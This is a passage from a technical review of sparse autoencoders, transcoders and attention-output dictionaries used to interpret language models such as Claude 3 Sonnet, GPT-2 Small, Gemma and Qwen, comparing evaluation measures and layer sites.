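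Other papers have changed the method. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses TopK but makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues did, to make training more stable. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) decomposes the separate token vectors inside a sentence encoder, using a dictionary of only 64 directions. It uses labels to train the dictionary to predict grammatical categories, such as part of speech, as well as reconstruct the vectors. It also aligns the reconstructions with the encoder's static token embeddings. One direction came to represent adjectives and another numerals. The labels make such directions easier to name, but finding grammar in the dictionary is to be expected when it was trained to predict grammar. Much of the other recent work applies the latents to practical tasks.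 *Latent Terms* (2026) uses them as search terms, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses them to analyse collections of text.

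## Decomposing the residual stream and MLP layers of language models

In a language model, researchers can test a latent on new text and change it to see how the output responds, which a table of word embeddings doesn't allow. MLP neurons come from a single layer and have natural axes, so an SAE there is only worth training if its latents are easier to interpret than the neurons. The residual stream has no comparable baseline, since Cunningham and colleagues found its individual entries no easier to interpret than random directions. But the stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a latent there could come from any of them.

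Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, suspect that large models often spread one feature over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on one of those layers would capture only part of the feature, but the residual stream adds the parts together. The stream is also narrower than the layer of MLP neurons, so SAEs on it take less compute to train.

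### MLP neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and mostly examined one with 4,096. During training, they occasionally reset latents that had stopped firing, matching them to vectors the SAE was reconstructing badly.

One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, which is easy to test for because a program can recognise the characters. The first test measured specificity, or how often the script is present when the latent is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

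The latent did less well on the second test, sensitivity, which measures how often it fires when Arabic script is present. In a sample of texts, it missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different latent fired on exactly those. When the tokenizer split an Arabic character into two tokens, the latent usually fired only on the second, and yet another latent fired on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and a score for Arabic script was 0.74. Several latents together represent the script, so this one alone would be an imperfect detector.

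To test the latent's effect on output, Bricken and colleagues switched it off while the model processed Arabic text, which lowered the probabilities the model assigned to the Arabic tokens. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model then generated text that matched the latent's description.

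No single neuron does what the latent does. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons have substantial weights in the latent's direction. Bricken and colleagues also found a similar latent in an SAE trained on the neurons of a second transformer, which started from a different random initialization. The two latents' activities had a correlation of 0.91.

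Latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as text, gave broadly similar results. The researchers had picked all four because they were easy to test, so they also compared a wider sample of latents with neurons. One of the team rated 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis and a score above 8 means the latent or neuron is quite interpretable. In an automated test, a language model used a description of each latent or neuron to judge whether it promotes a given next token. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

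This was strong evidence that an SAE can improve on neurons, but only for a very small model. In a layer with 512 neurons, each neuron probably has to serve many purposes. The 2026 studies that defended neurons used much larger models, where the SAE's advantage may be smaller.

### An earlier dictionary for BERT

Researchers decomposed the residual stream with sparse coding before they used SAEs. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended the work on word embeddings to BERT, an early language model from Google with 12 layers. They pooled the 768-entry vectors from all the layers and learned a single dictionary with non-negative activations. They gave frequent words less weight so that words like "the" wouldn't dominate.

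A shared dictionary made it possible to follow a single direction, such as one that responds to "left", through the network. At the input, its average activation was the same whether "left" was a verb ("he left the house") or something else ("the left hand"). At layer 2 it was higher for the verb, and at layer 4 the direction almost separated the two uses by itself. It detected the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The direction had the easier task, though, because it only had to handle one of the words that the labelling model handles.

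Other patterns appeared later in the network. One direction came to represent measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples fit that pattern at layer 4 or 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.

Yun and colleagues also rewrote sentences to test what activates a direction. A direction for strings of adjectives had an activation of 9.5 on a phrase from a music review. The activation fell to 8.2 when they made the adjectives negative and to 6.2 when they made them neutral, and it was zero on an unrelated sentence. They didn't change any activations to see how BERT's output would change, so they couldn't tell whether BERT uses the directions.

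### Small Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. A typical run used 5 to 50 million vectors and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They compared automated interpretability scores for the latents with scores for four alternatives:

- the stream's own entries
- random directions
- principal components
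- directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are as far as possible from a normal distribution.

The SAE latents scored far higher in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the last layer. The scoring method may partly explain this. Latents in late layers are often easiest to describe by what they make the model predict, and the language model that wrote the descriptions had no information about that. For example, one latent in the last layer fires inside parentheses and promotes tokens that close them.

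A better test asked whether a few latents control a particular prediction. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". In a second version, Vanessa takes Bob's place. The researchers recorded the latents' activations on both versions. Then they ran the first version again and changed a chosen set of latents to their values from the second:

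x′ = x + Σᵢ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is latent i's activation on the sentence about Bob and f′ᵢ is its activation on the one about Vanessa. The fewer latents that must be changed to bring the predictions close to those for the second sentence, the better the dictionary isolates what the model uses. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the SAE needed fewer and smaller changes than principal components did. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

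The reconstructions lost a lot of information. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or about 0.47.

Cunningham and colleagues also looked for a natural level of sparsity. As they raised the sparsity penalty, reconstruction worsened smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark a correct setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. The evidence is weak, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later showed on synthetic data that reconstruction error can favour the wrong number of active latents even when a correct number exists.

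The same method had mixed success at MLP sites. Many latents were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which leaves fewer working latents than neurons. The early layers were an exception.

Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents alive at MLP sites, though tying them did no harm on the residual stream. The lack of a decoder bias probably also contributed to the dead latents at MLP sites. This bias can absorb a constant offset, which neuron activations are likely to have because the nonlinearity removes most negative values. The SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained had a decoder bias and also reset dead latents, which may be why they worked better on neurons.

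### Claude 3 Sonnet

These early studies left it unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and took vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They trained three dictionaries:

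| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Remaining latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate on any of 10 million sampled tokens, so some dead latents may represent something rare.

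The best-known latent fires on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the latent at 10 times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Another latent responds to errors in computer code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it isn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs. Holding the latent at a high value made the model output an error message for correct code. Holding it at a large negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

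A third latent responds to functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. Templeton and colleagues increased its activation while the model read a function that multiplies its two inputs. When asked for the function's output on inputs 1 and 2, the model answered 3 instead of 2 and described the function as returning a sum.

These examples show that the directions can cause the behaviour their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence of what the latents normally do, because the researchers used activations 3 to 10 times higher than any they had observed. Switching off latents that are already active avoids this problem. In one test, the model read that John wants to be alone and had to complete "John feels". The two latents that most increased the probability of "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The most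 active latents weren't always the most influential. A latent for the phrase "want to be" fired strongly but contributed much less to the answer.

Most latents in the SAE's smallest dictionary did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. In a random sample, latents were also easier to interpret than neurons.

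The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. For the largest dictionary, that frequency was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion living latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

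Several latents can together describe a concept that has no latent of its own. New York City, for example, could be described by one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought the full set of features might be orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model.

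They also acknowledged the more basic problem that low error and high sparsity are only stand-ins for what they wanted. They had no independent list of the model's features to check the latents against. They measured how specific their latents were, but found no rigorous way to measure sensitivity for abstract concepts. The training text also contained no conversations in the format people use with Claude.

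### What newer models have added

Since this study and OpenAI's work on GPT-4 a few weeks later, researchers have mostly applied sparse autoencoders to more layers and more models rather than training larger dictionaries. Some releases include autoencoders for every main site in a model.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. The dictionaries have between 32,768 and 131,072 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. Some of the models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP layer with many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. This complicates an SAE on the neurons but makes little difference to one on the residual stream. The residual stream of one of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 2,048 dimensions, the same as a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The release includes dictionaries for Qwen3-30B-A3B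 with 64 times as many latents as dimensions, to capture finer features.

Researchers have also become less likely to rely on the SAE for everything. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trains BatchTopK SAEs on two chat models, with 131,072 latents, a k of 64 and 500 million training vectors. It uses the SAEs only to interpret directions found by another method, by showing which texts activate the matching latents. It uses the original directions to change the models' behaviour.

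### One dictionary for all layers

When each layer has its own SAE, the latents in one layer have no built-in connection to those in the next, so it is hard to follow a feature through the model. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by training a single TopK SAE on residual stream vectors from all layers. Each layer's vector at each token is a separate training example, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 12,000 examples in a 12-layer model. Most of their SAEs had 64 times as many latents as dimensions and a k of 32.

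The residual stream carries information forward, and its vectors at neighbouring layers are fairly similar. Lawson and colleagues therefore expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on for that token. To check this, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over the layers. For latent j on one token, the share of activity at layer ℓ is:

p(ℓ) = fⱼ(ℓ) / Σ fⱼ(ℓ′)

The sum runs over all layers ℓ′. The variance of the layer number under these shares is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and grows as its activity spreads across more layers.

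Suppose a latent fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half, always with the same strength. The variance of its active layer is zero for each token, but when all the tokens are pooled, the mean layer is 6 and the variance is 9.

The real latents behaved much like this one. In the Pythia models, the pooled variance of a typical latent was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, so most latents were active at many layers. But the variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's pooled variance, so for a given token, a latent was usually active at one layer or a few close together.

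This seems to conflict with Yun and colleagues, who found that the importance of each direction in BERT rose and fell smoothly from layer to layer. They concluded that a strong feature from an early layer persists to the end with gradually less weight. But they measured importance by averaging the 1,000 highest activations at each layer, which could come from different tokens at different layers. Their measure is closer to the pooled variance, so it can't show whether a direction stays active for the same token.

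The switching may occur because the model represents the same information along different directions in different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's vectors into roughly the coordinates of the last layer. With this translation, activity for a single token spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern was similar.

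The SAE itself may also contribute. Only 32 latents can be active at each layer, so a feature that is still present can drop out of those 32 when later layers add stronger ones. The results are most reliable for the Pythia models, where inserting the reconstructions increased the loss by 0.40 to 0.57, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 2 2B.

Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the vectors from all layers into one. This suits features spread over several layers better, but it gives each token only one code for the whole network, so it can't show how a latent's activity changes from layer to layer, which was their original question.

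### Transcoders

An SAE on an MLP layer's output can identify what the layer wrote to the residual stream, but not how the layer computed it. Suppose an SAE just before the layer has a latent for Polish surnames, and an SAE just after it has a latent that seems to depend on the first. The connection runs through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so researchers can change the first latent on one sentence and measure the effect on the second latent, but the effect may differ on another sentence. The second latent might also activate on English surnames, or sometimes fail to activate on Polish ones.

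Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the layer with something simpler. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it receives the MLP layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

loss = ‖MLP(x) − (Dz + b)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target, which is MLP(x) instead of x. Each latent therefore describes a step in the MLP's computation. Its encoder direction wᵢ detects a pattern in the layer's input, and its decoder direction dᵢ is what the latent adds to the residual stream in response.

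This makes connections between layers easy to calculate. On the same token, latent i in one layer contributes the following to the pre-activation of latent j in a later layer:

zᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed after training. If the dot product is 0.5 and latent i has an activation of 4, latent i adds 2 to latent j. If the dot product is zero, latent i never directly affects latent j. A similar formula covers contributions that reach a later token through an attention head.

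Similarly, the dot product of a latent's encoder direction with each token embedding shows which tokens activate the latent directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggests that it responds to Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn this way without reading the texts that activate a latent. In one of nine case studies, they traced strong contributions to a latent from earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it fires on semicolons between citations in brackets, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

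Transcoders seem to be about as interpretable as SAEs and to preserve the model's predictions about as well. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the MLP layer's input, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. Of the interpretable latents, 6 of the transcoder's and 16 of the SAE's fired on a single token regardless of context. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs on the MLP output at the same L0. However, the researchers chose the learning rate for the transcoders and used it for both, so the SAEs might have done better with a rate chosen for them.

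Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder's latents with neurons on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They kept only the most relevant latents or neurons in one important MLP layer and set the rest to zero. When they kept fewer than 24, the latents preserved more of the model's ability than the neurons did. The main latents fired on years in a certain range and promoted the years that followed. Adding the 24th latent, which promoted all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer's performance.

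A transcoder has to match the MLP layer's output but doesn't have to compute it in the same way, so its latents could give a simple account of a calculation that the model does differently. This is a more serious concern than for an SAE, because researchers use transcoders to explain the calculation. Circuit analysis with transcoders also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can trace what an attention head moved from one token to another but can't explain why the head attended to the first token. Researchers have also used transcoders outside language, for example in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025).

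## Decomposing attention outputs and comparing sites within one model

Attention moves information between tokens, so researchers can use an SAE on the attention output to study both what a piece of information is and where it came from. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 Small, the second layer of the two-layer model GELU-2L, and one layer of Gemma-2B, an early open model from Google.

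### Splitting a latent by head

The output matrix of an attention layer merges the results of all the heads into one vector, which makes the heads' contributions hard to separate. Kissane and colleagues therefore trained their SAEs on the heads' results from just before the merge, concatenated at each token. In GPT-2 Small, this gives a vector with 64 entries for each of the 12 heads. Because the output matrix is linear, they expected to find the same features on either side of it. They trained one SAE per layer instead of one per head so that a single latent could cover a feature that several heads produce together.

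Each decoder direction then also consists of one stretch per head. The length of a stretch indicates how much of the latent comes from that head:

share of head k in latent i = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + …)

Suppose a layer has three heads with two entries each, and a latent's direction is (0.48, 0.64 | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0). The heads' parts have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 1.4, so their shares are 57%, 43% and 0%. These shares are only a rough guide to how much each head adds to the residual stream, because the output matrix can stretch or shrink each head's part differently. If it shrank the second head's part to a third of its length and left the first unchanged, the two heads would add vectors of length 0.8 and 0.2.

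The shares describe a latent in general. To explain its activation on one particular token, Kissane and colleagues split the pre-activation instead. Leaving out the biases, it is a sum with one term per head:

pre-activation = wᵢ₁ · z₁ + wᵢ₂ · z₂ + …

Here zₖ is the result of head k, and wᵢₖ is the corresponding part of the encoder direction. If the three terms are 3, 1 and −0.5, the pre-activation is 3.5, mostly from the first head. Each head's result is itself a weighted sum over tokens, so the same method can split a term by token. If the first head gives an earlier token a weight of 0.9, and that token's vector has a dot product of 3 with the head's part of the encoder direction, the token contributes 2.7 of the head's 3. As with transcoders, the method takes the attention weights as given.

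### How good the dictionaries were

In GPT-2 Small, L0 ranged from 3 to 21 and loss recovered from 76% to 99%, depending on the layer. Kissane and colleagues judged 80% of the sampled latents interpretable on average. These are some of their results:

| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
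| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| GELU-2L, second layer | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The interpretability figures come from only 30 latents per layer, excluding dead ones, rated by two of the paper's authors. Their criteria were fairly strict and included a clear pattern in all 20 of a latent's strongest examples. The 95% confidence interval is 41% to 77% for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and 83% to nearly 100% for layer 4, so those two layers probably differ, but many of the others are too close to rank. For Gemma-2B the interval is 47% to 83%, so its lower score may be due to chance. It may also reflect the settings, since the Gemma dictionary had 8 times as many latents as the vector has entries, compared with at least 32 times for GPT-2 Small.

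Kissane and colleagues point out that the zero baseline also makes loss recovered hard to compare between sites. Zeroing the residual stream destroys a model's predictions, while zeroing one attention layer may barely affect them. Suppose the first raises the loss from 3 to 10 and the second raises it from 3 to 3.2. An SAE that adds 0.05 to the loss would score 99.3% on the residual stream and 75% on the attention output.

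### The "board" latent

The most thoroughly tested latent comes from GELU-2L and predicts the token "board" by induction, completing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "blackboard" occurs early in a passage and "black" appears again later, the latent fires on the second "black".

Kissane and colleagues first tested simpler explanations. One was that the latent responds to any repeated sequence, but in random repeated text it fired only before "board". Another was that it fires whenever the model predicts "board". To test this, they wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a "chalk", where "board" is the obvious next token. The latent did not fire until they added an earlier "chalkboard" to the sentence.

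They also used a simple program to find every place in a million tokens where the latent should fire. The latent didn't fire in 68 of them. In all 68, "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because another repeated sequence was a better match. At low activations, the latent also fired in places the program didn't flag, some of which were looser cases of the same pattern.

One head, already known to perform induction, accounted for 94% of the variance in the latent's activation. When the activation was above 5, over 99.9% of the variance came from earlier "board" tokens. Removing the latent increased the loss, and 82% of that increase came from places where "board" was the correct next token. Few latents at any site have evidence like this for each step from the earlier token to the model's output.

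The same dictionary seems to contain hundreds of similar latents for other tokens. Kissane and colleagues selected the 586 latents whose share from the induction head was at least 60%, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for induction. Only 3 of 500 latents with little connection to that head passed. If a large model has one such latent for every token in its vocabulary, its dictionary will need to be very wide.

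Kissane and colleagues knew of no induction latents from SAEs on MLP layers and hypothesised that they are unique to attention, because induction requires copying information from an earlier token, which an MLP layer can't do. But the attention output is added to the residual stream, so an SAE trained on the residual stream could learn the same latents, and a later MLP layer could respond to the copied information. They did not search other sites of the same model for induction latents, so the hypothesis remains untested.

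Other latents combined several heads. One was active inside questions beginning with "Which" and promoted the question mark. Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of its variance, so separate SAEs for each head might have split it.

### What the latents revealed about heads

Kissane and colleagues used the head shares to find the ten latents most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were clearly related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do more than one job. This estimate depends on what counts as a related latent. A head whose latents respond to several unrelated topics could be doing one general job, tracking context.

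The cases they checked without the SAE are more convincing. The latents for one head in layer 10 suggested that the head both copies digits and completes web addresses. Removing it hurt both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer.

Another case concerned two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant. The latents suggested that one of them needs a longer match, so it completes "A B C … A B" but not "B C … B". In random repeated text, this head's attention to the right token rose from under 0.3 with a one-token match to over 0.7 with a match of two or more tokens. The other head's attention was already about 0.7 with a one-token match. On ordinary text, shortening the match to one token reduced the first head's attention from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43.

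The latents also helped explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to Mary. Earlier research had shown that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal records. Three latents in layer 5 indicated that the signal records whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of two attention layers with outputs from altered sentences. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name when the alterations were new names and filler text in two places, but 43% when the only alteration was changing "and" to "alongside".

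On this task, the SAEs were too inaccurate in layer 0 and the later layers for the researchers to trace the whole calculation. They were most useful as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

### Collections that cover several sites

Comparing sites fairly requires SAEs trained on the same model with the same recipe. Several public collections provide them, including *Gemma Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2*. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 dictionaries trained on Llama-3.1-8B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes the Qwen3-Instruct SAE collection. It complements *Qwen-Scope*, which has only residual-stream dictionaries.

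The table lists the dictionaries available for every layer of a model:

| Collection | Models | Sites | Dictionary sizes | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Residual, attention, MLP | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | JumpReLU |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16K, 256K | JumpReLU |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual, attention, MLP, transcoders | 32K, 128K | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
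| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual | 32K to 128K | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B | Residual, attention, MLP | 16K and 65K (1.7B); 16K (4B) | JumpReLU |

*Gemma Scope* has residual-stream dictionaries of up to a million latents for a few layers of the 2B and 9B models, and covers three layers of the 27B model. *Gemma Scope 2* adds more dictionary sizes at four layers of each model, but only the residual-stream dictionaries reach a million latents. Qwen3-Instruct SAE also covers the residual stream in layers 0 to 8 of Qwen3-8B.

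Scores from different collections are hard to compare, even for the same site. Both Gemma collections use attention vectors from before the output matrix, as Kissane and colleagues did. Qwen3-Instruct SAE instead uses vectors from after it, so users can't split its latents by head.

The collections also define explained variance differently. *Llama Scope* uses 1 − ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖², without subtracting the mean from x in the denominator. An SAE that always returned the mean vector would score zero on the usual measure, but it would score 90% on this one if the mean were three times as long as the vector of standard deviations.

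He, Shu and colleagues rarely had trouble with dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss, although the low effective rank of attention outputs can leave most latents dead in this same model. Their training gives more latents a chance to learn by starting with as many active latents as the vector has dimensions and lowering the number to k over the first 10% of steps.

### Two measures, different rankings

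The site that is hardest to replace with a reconstruction differs between the Gemma and Qwen collections. In the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs raised the model's loss more than attention or MLP SAEs did, although explained variance was about the same at all three sites. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

He, Wang and colleagues found that residual-stream and MLP SAEs preserved the predictions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B better than attention SAEs did. On the 4B model, however, explained variance was high for the attention output and the residual stream but notably lower for the MLP output in the middle layers. The two measures therefore rank attention and MLP SAEs in opposite orders in those layers.

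Both can be right because the measures treat errors differently. Explained variance compares the error with the variation at that site, whatever its direction. The increase in loss depends on the error's absolute size and on how much later layers respond to it. For small errors, a rough model is:

increase in loss ≈ sensitivity × total variance × (1 − explained variance)

Sensitivity here means the cost of one unit of squared error in the directions where the SAE makes its errors. With invented numbers, the three sites could look like this:

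| Site | Total variance | Explained variance | Squared error | Sensitivity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 100 | 90% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.100 |
| MLP output | 4 | 60% | 1.6 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| Attention output | 4 | 90% | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The MLP SAE has the lowest explained variance but does the least damage. The residual-stream SAE does the most damage, as in the Gemma models. If the residual-stream SAE's errors were in directions that have little effect on later layers, with a sensitivity of 0.001, it would do the least damage, with an increase of 0.010.

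Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that residual-stream errors are damaging because the stream carries everything from earlier layers to later ones. A single attention or MLP layer usually adds only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large relative error in its output is small compared with the whole. This is plausible for Gemma, but it can't be the whole explanation, because residual-stream SAEs should then do more damage in the Qwen models too, and they don't.

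He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual stream and MLP output represent meaning more directly, while the attention output is more closely tied to relations between tokens, so errors there do more harm. They also suggest that explained variance is low in the middle MLP layers because the features there are more complex and entangled. They tested neither idea. Differences between the collections in the models, the training text and the point where they take the attention vector could also contribute. Adding random errors of equal size at each site would show how much of the difference comes from the model's sensitivity and how much from the SAEs.

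Explained variance and the preservation of predictions also diverge in some of the other Qwen results. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally preserved predictions better. On the attention output of the 1.7B model, SAEs with 65K latents preserved predictions less consistently across layers than those with 16K at the same L0. He, Wang and colleagues suspect feature splitting and absorption, but poor training of the larger dictionary could give the same result.

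How well an SAE preserves the model's performance also depends on the layer. On Qwen3-1.7B, residual-stream and MLP SAEs preserved most of the performance in the first two layers, much less in the next few, and gradually more from layer 5 on. A comparison of sites at one layer may therefore not hold at another.

Token position also affects the sites differently. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error of attention SAEs rose over roughly the first 100 tokens and then levelled off. For MLP SAEs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention layers do more computation when there is more earlier text to use, while MLP layers mostly process short local patterns. Testing attention SAEs only on short passages may therefore understate their error on long ones.

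### Separating the senses of a word

Both measures concern reconstruction, so they can't show whether the latents at one site separate meanings better than those at another. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, such as "space" for astronauts and "space" between teeth. For each sentence, they found the latent with the highest activation on the shared word. Ideally, the two sentences have the same top latent when the meanings match and different ones when they don't.

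They reported several scores:

- Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the same top latent.
- Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that get different top latents.
- Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that really do have the same meaning.
- F1 combines recall and precision.

In layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, the SAE on the attention output had a lower F1 score than the SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP output, but much higher specificity. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps to distinguish the senses of a word.

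This conclusion needs caution, because an SAE can score well on either measure without recognising meanings at all. The first two rows below are calculations for such cases, and the last is a public SAE for GPT-2 Small that they also tested:

| Top latents | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 100% | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| Always different | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
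| Public GPT-2 Small SAE | 94% | 38% | 73% | 66% |

The public SAE scores well on F1, but it gave the same top latent to 62% of the pairs with different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that random latents would get almost perfect specificity, and they recommend looking at all the scores together. The attention SAE's low F1 and high specificity are what one would expect if its top latent simply changed more often from sentence to sentence. That is likely whether or not the SAE distinguishes meanings, because the attention output mainly contains information from the surrounding text, while the residual stream still carries the word's own embedding. Accuracy is more informative, since always giving a pair the same top latent and always giving it different ones would both score 50%.

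The test also covers only one latent, although hundreds can be active in these SAEs. Their standard ReLU version had an L0 of 531, far above the usual range. A word's sense could be represented by a weaker latent or by several together.

### Choosing a site

The residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, so it is the natural choice for finding out what information a model has at some point or for changing its behaviour. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. One of the most active latents represented Chinese text, and suppressing it stopped the switching. Such changes can also have side effects. When He, Wang and colleagues strengthened a refusal latent in Qwen3-4B, refusals of unsafe requests in one test set rose from 69% to 95%, but refusals of safe ones rose from 3% to 52%.

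An SAE on the attention output is better for finding out which earlier tokens or heads supplied the information, preferably one trained on activations from before the output matrix is applied. A transcoder is better for studying the computation inside an MLP layer, but it may be less accurate. On a Gemma 2B model, transcoders raised the loss more than MLP SAEs did. Earlier results on GPT-2 Small showed the reverse, and Lieberum and colleagues could not explain the difference.

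Tracing a calculation through several layers requires dictionaries for every layer, and usually for more than one site. For other work on Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues recommend the four layers that have dictionaries in more sizes. For the residual stream, they suggest 64K or 256K latents and an L0 of about 30 to 60. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on two other models favoured a much higher L0 of around 200, so it is worth checking important latents against a dictionary with a higher L0.

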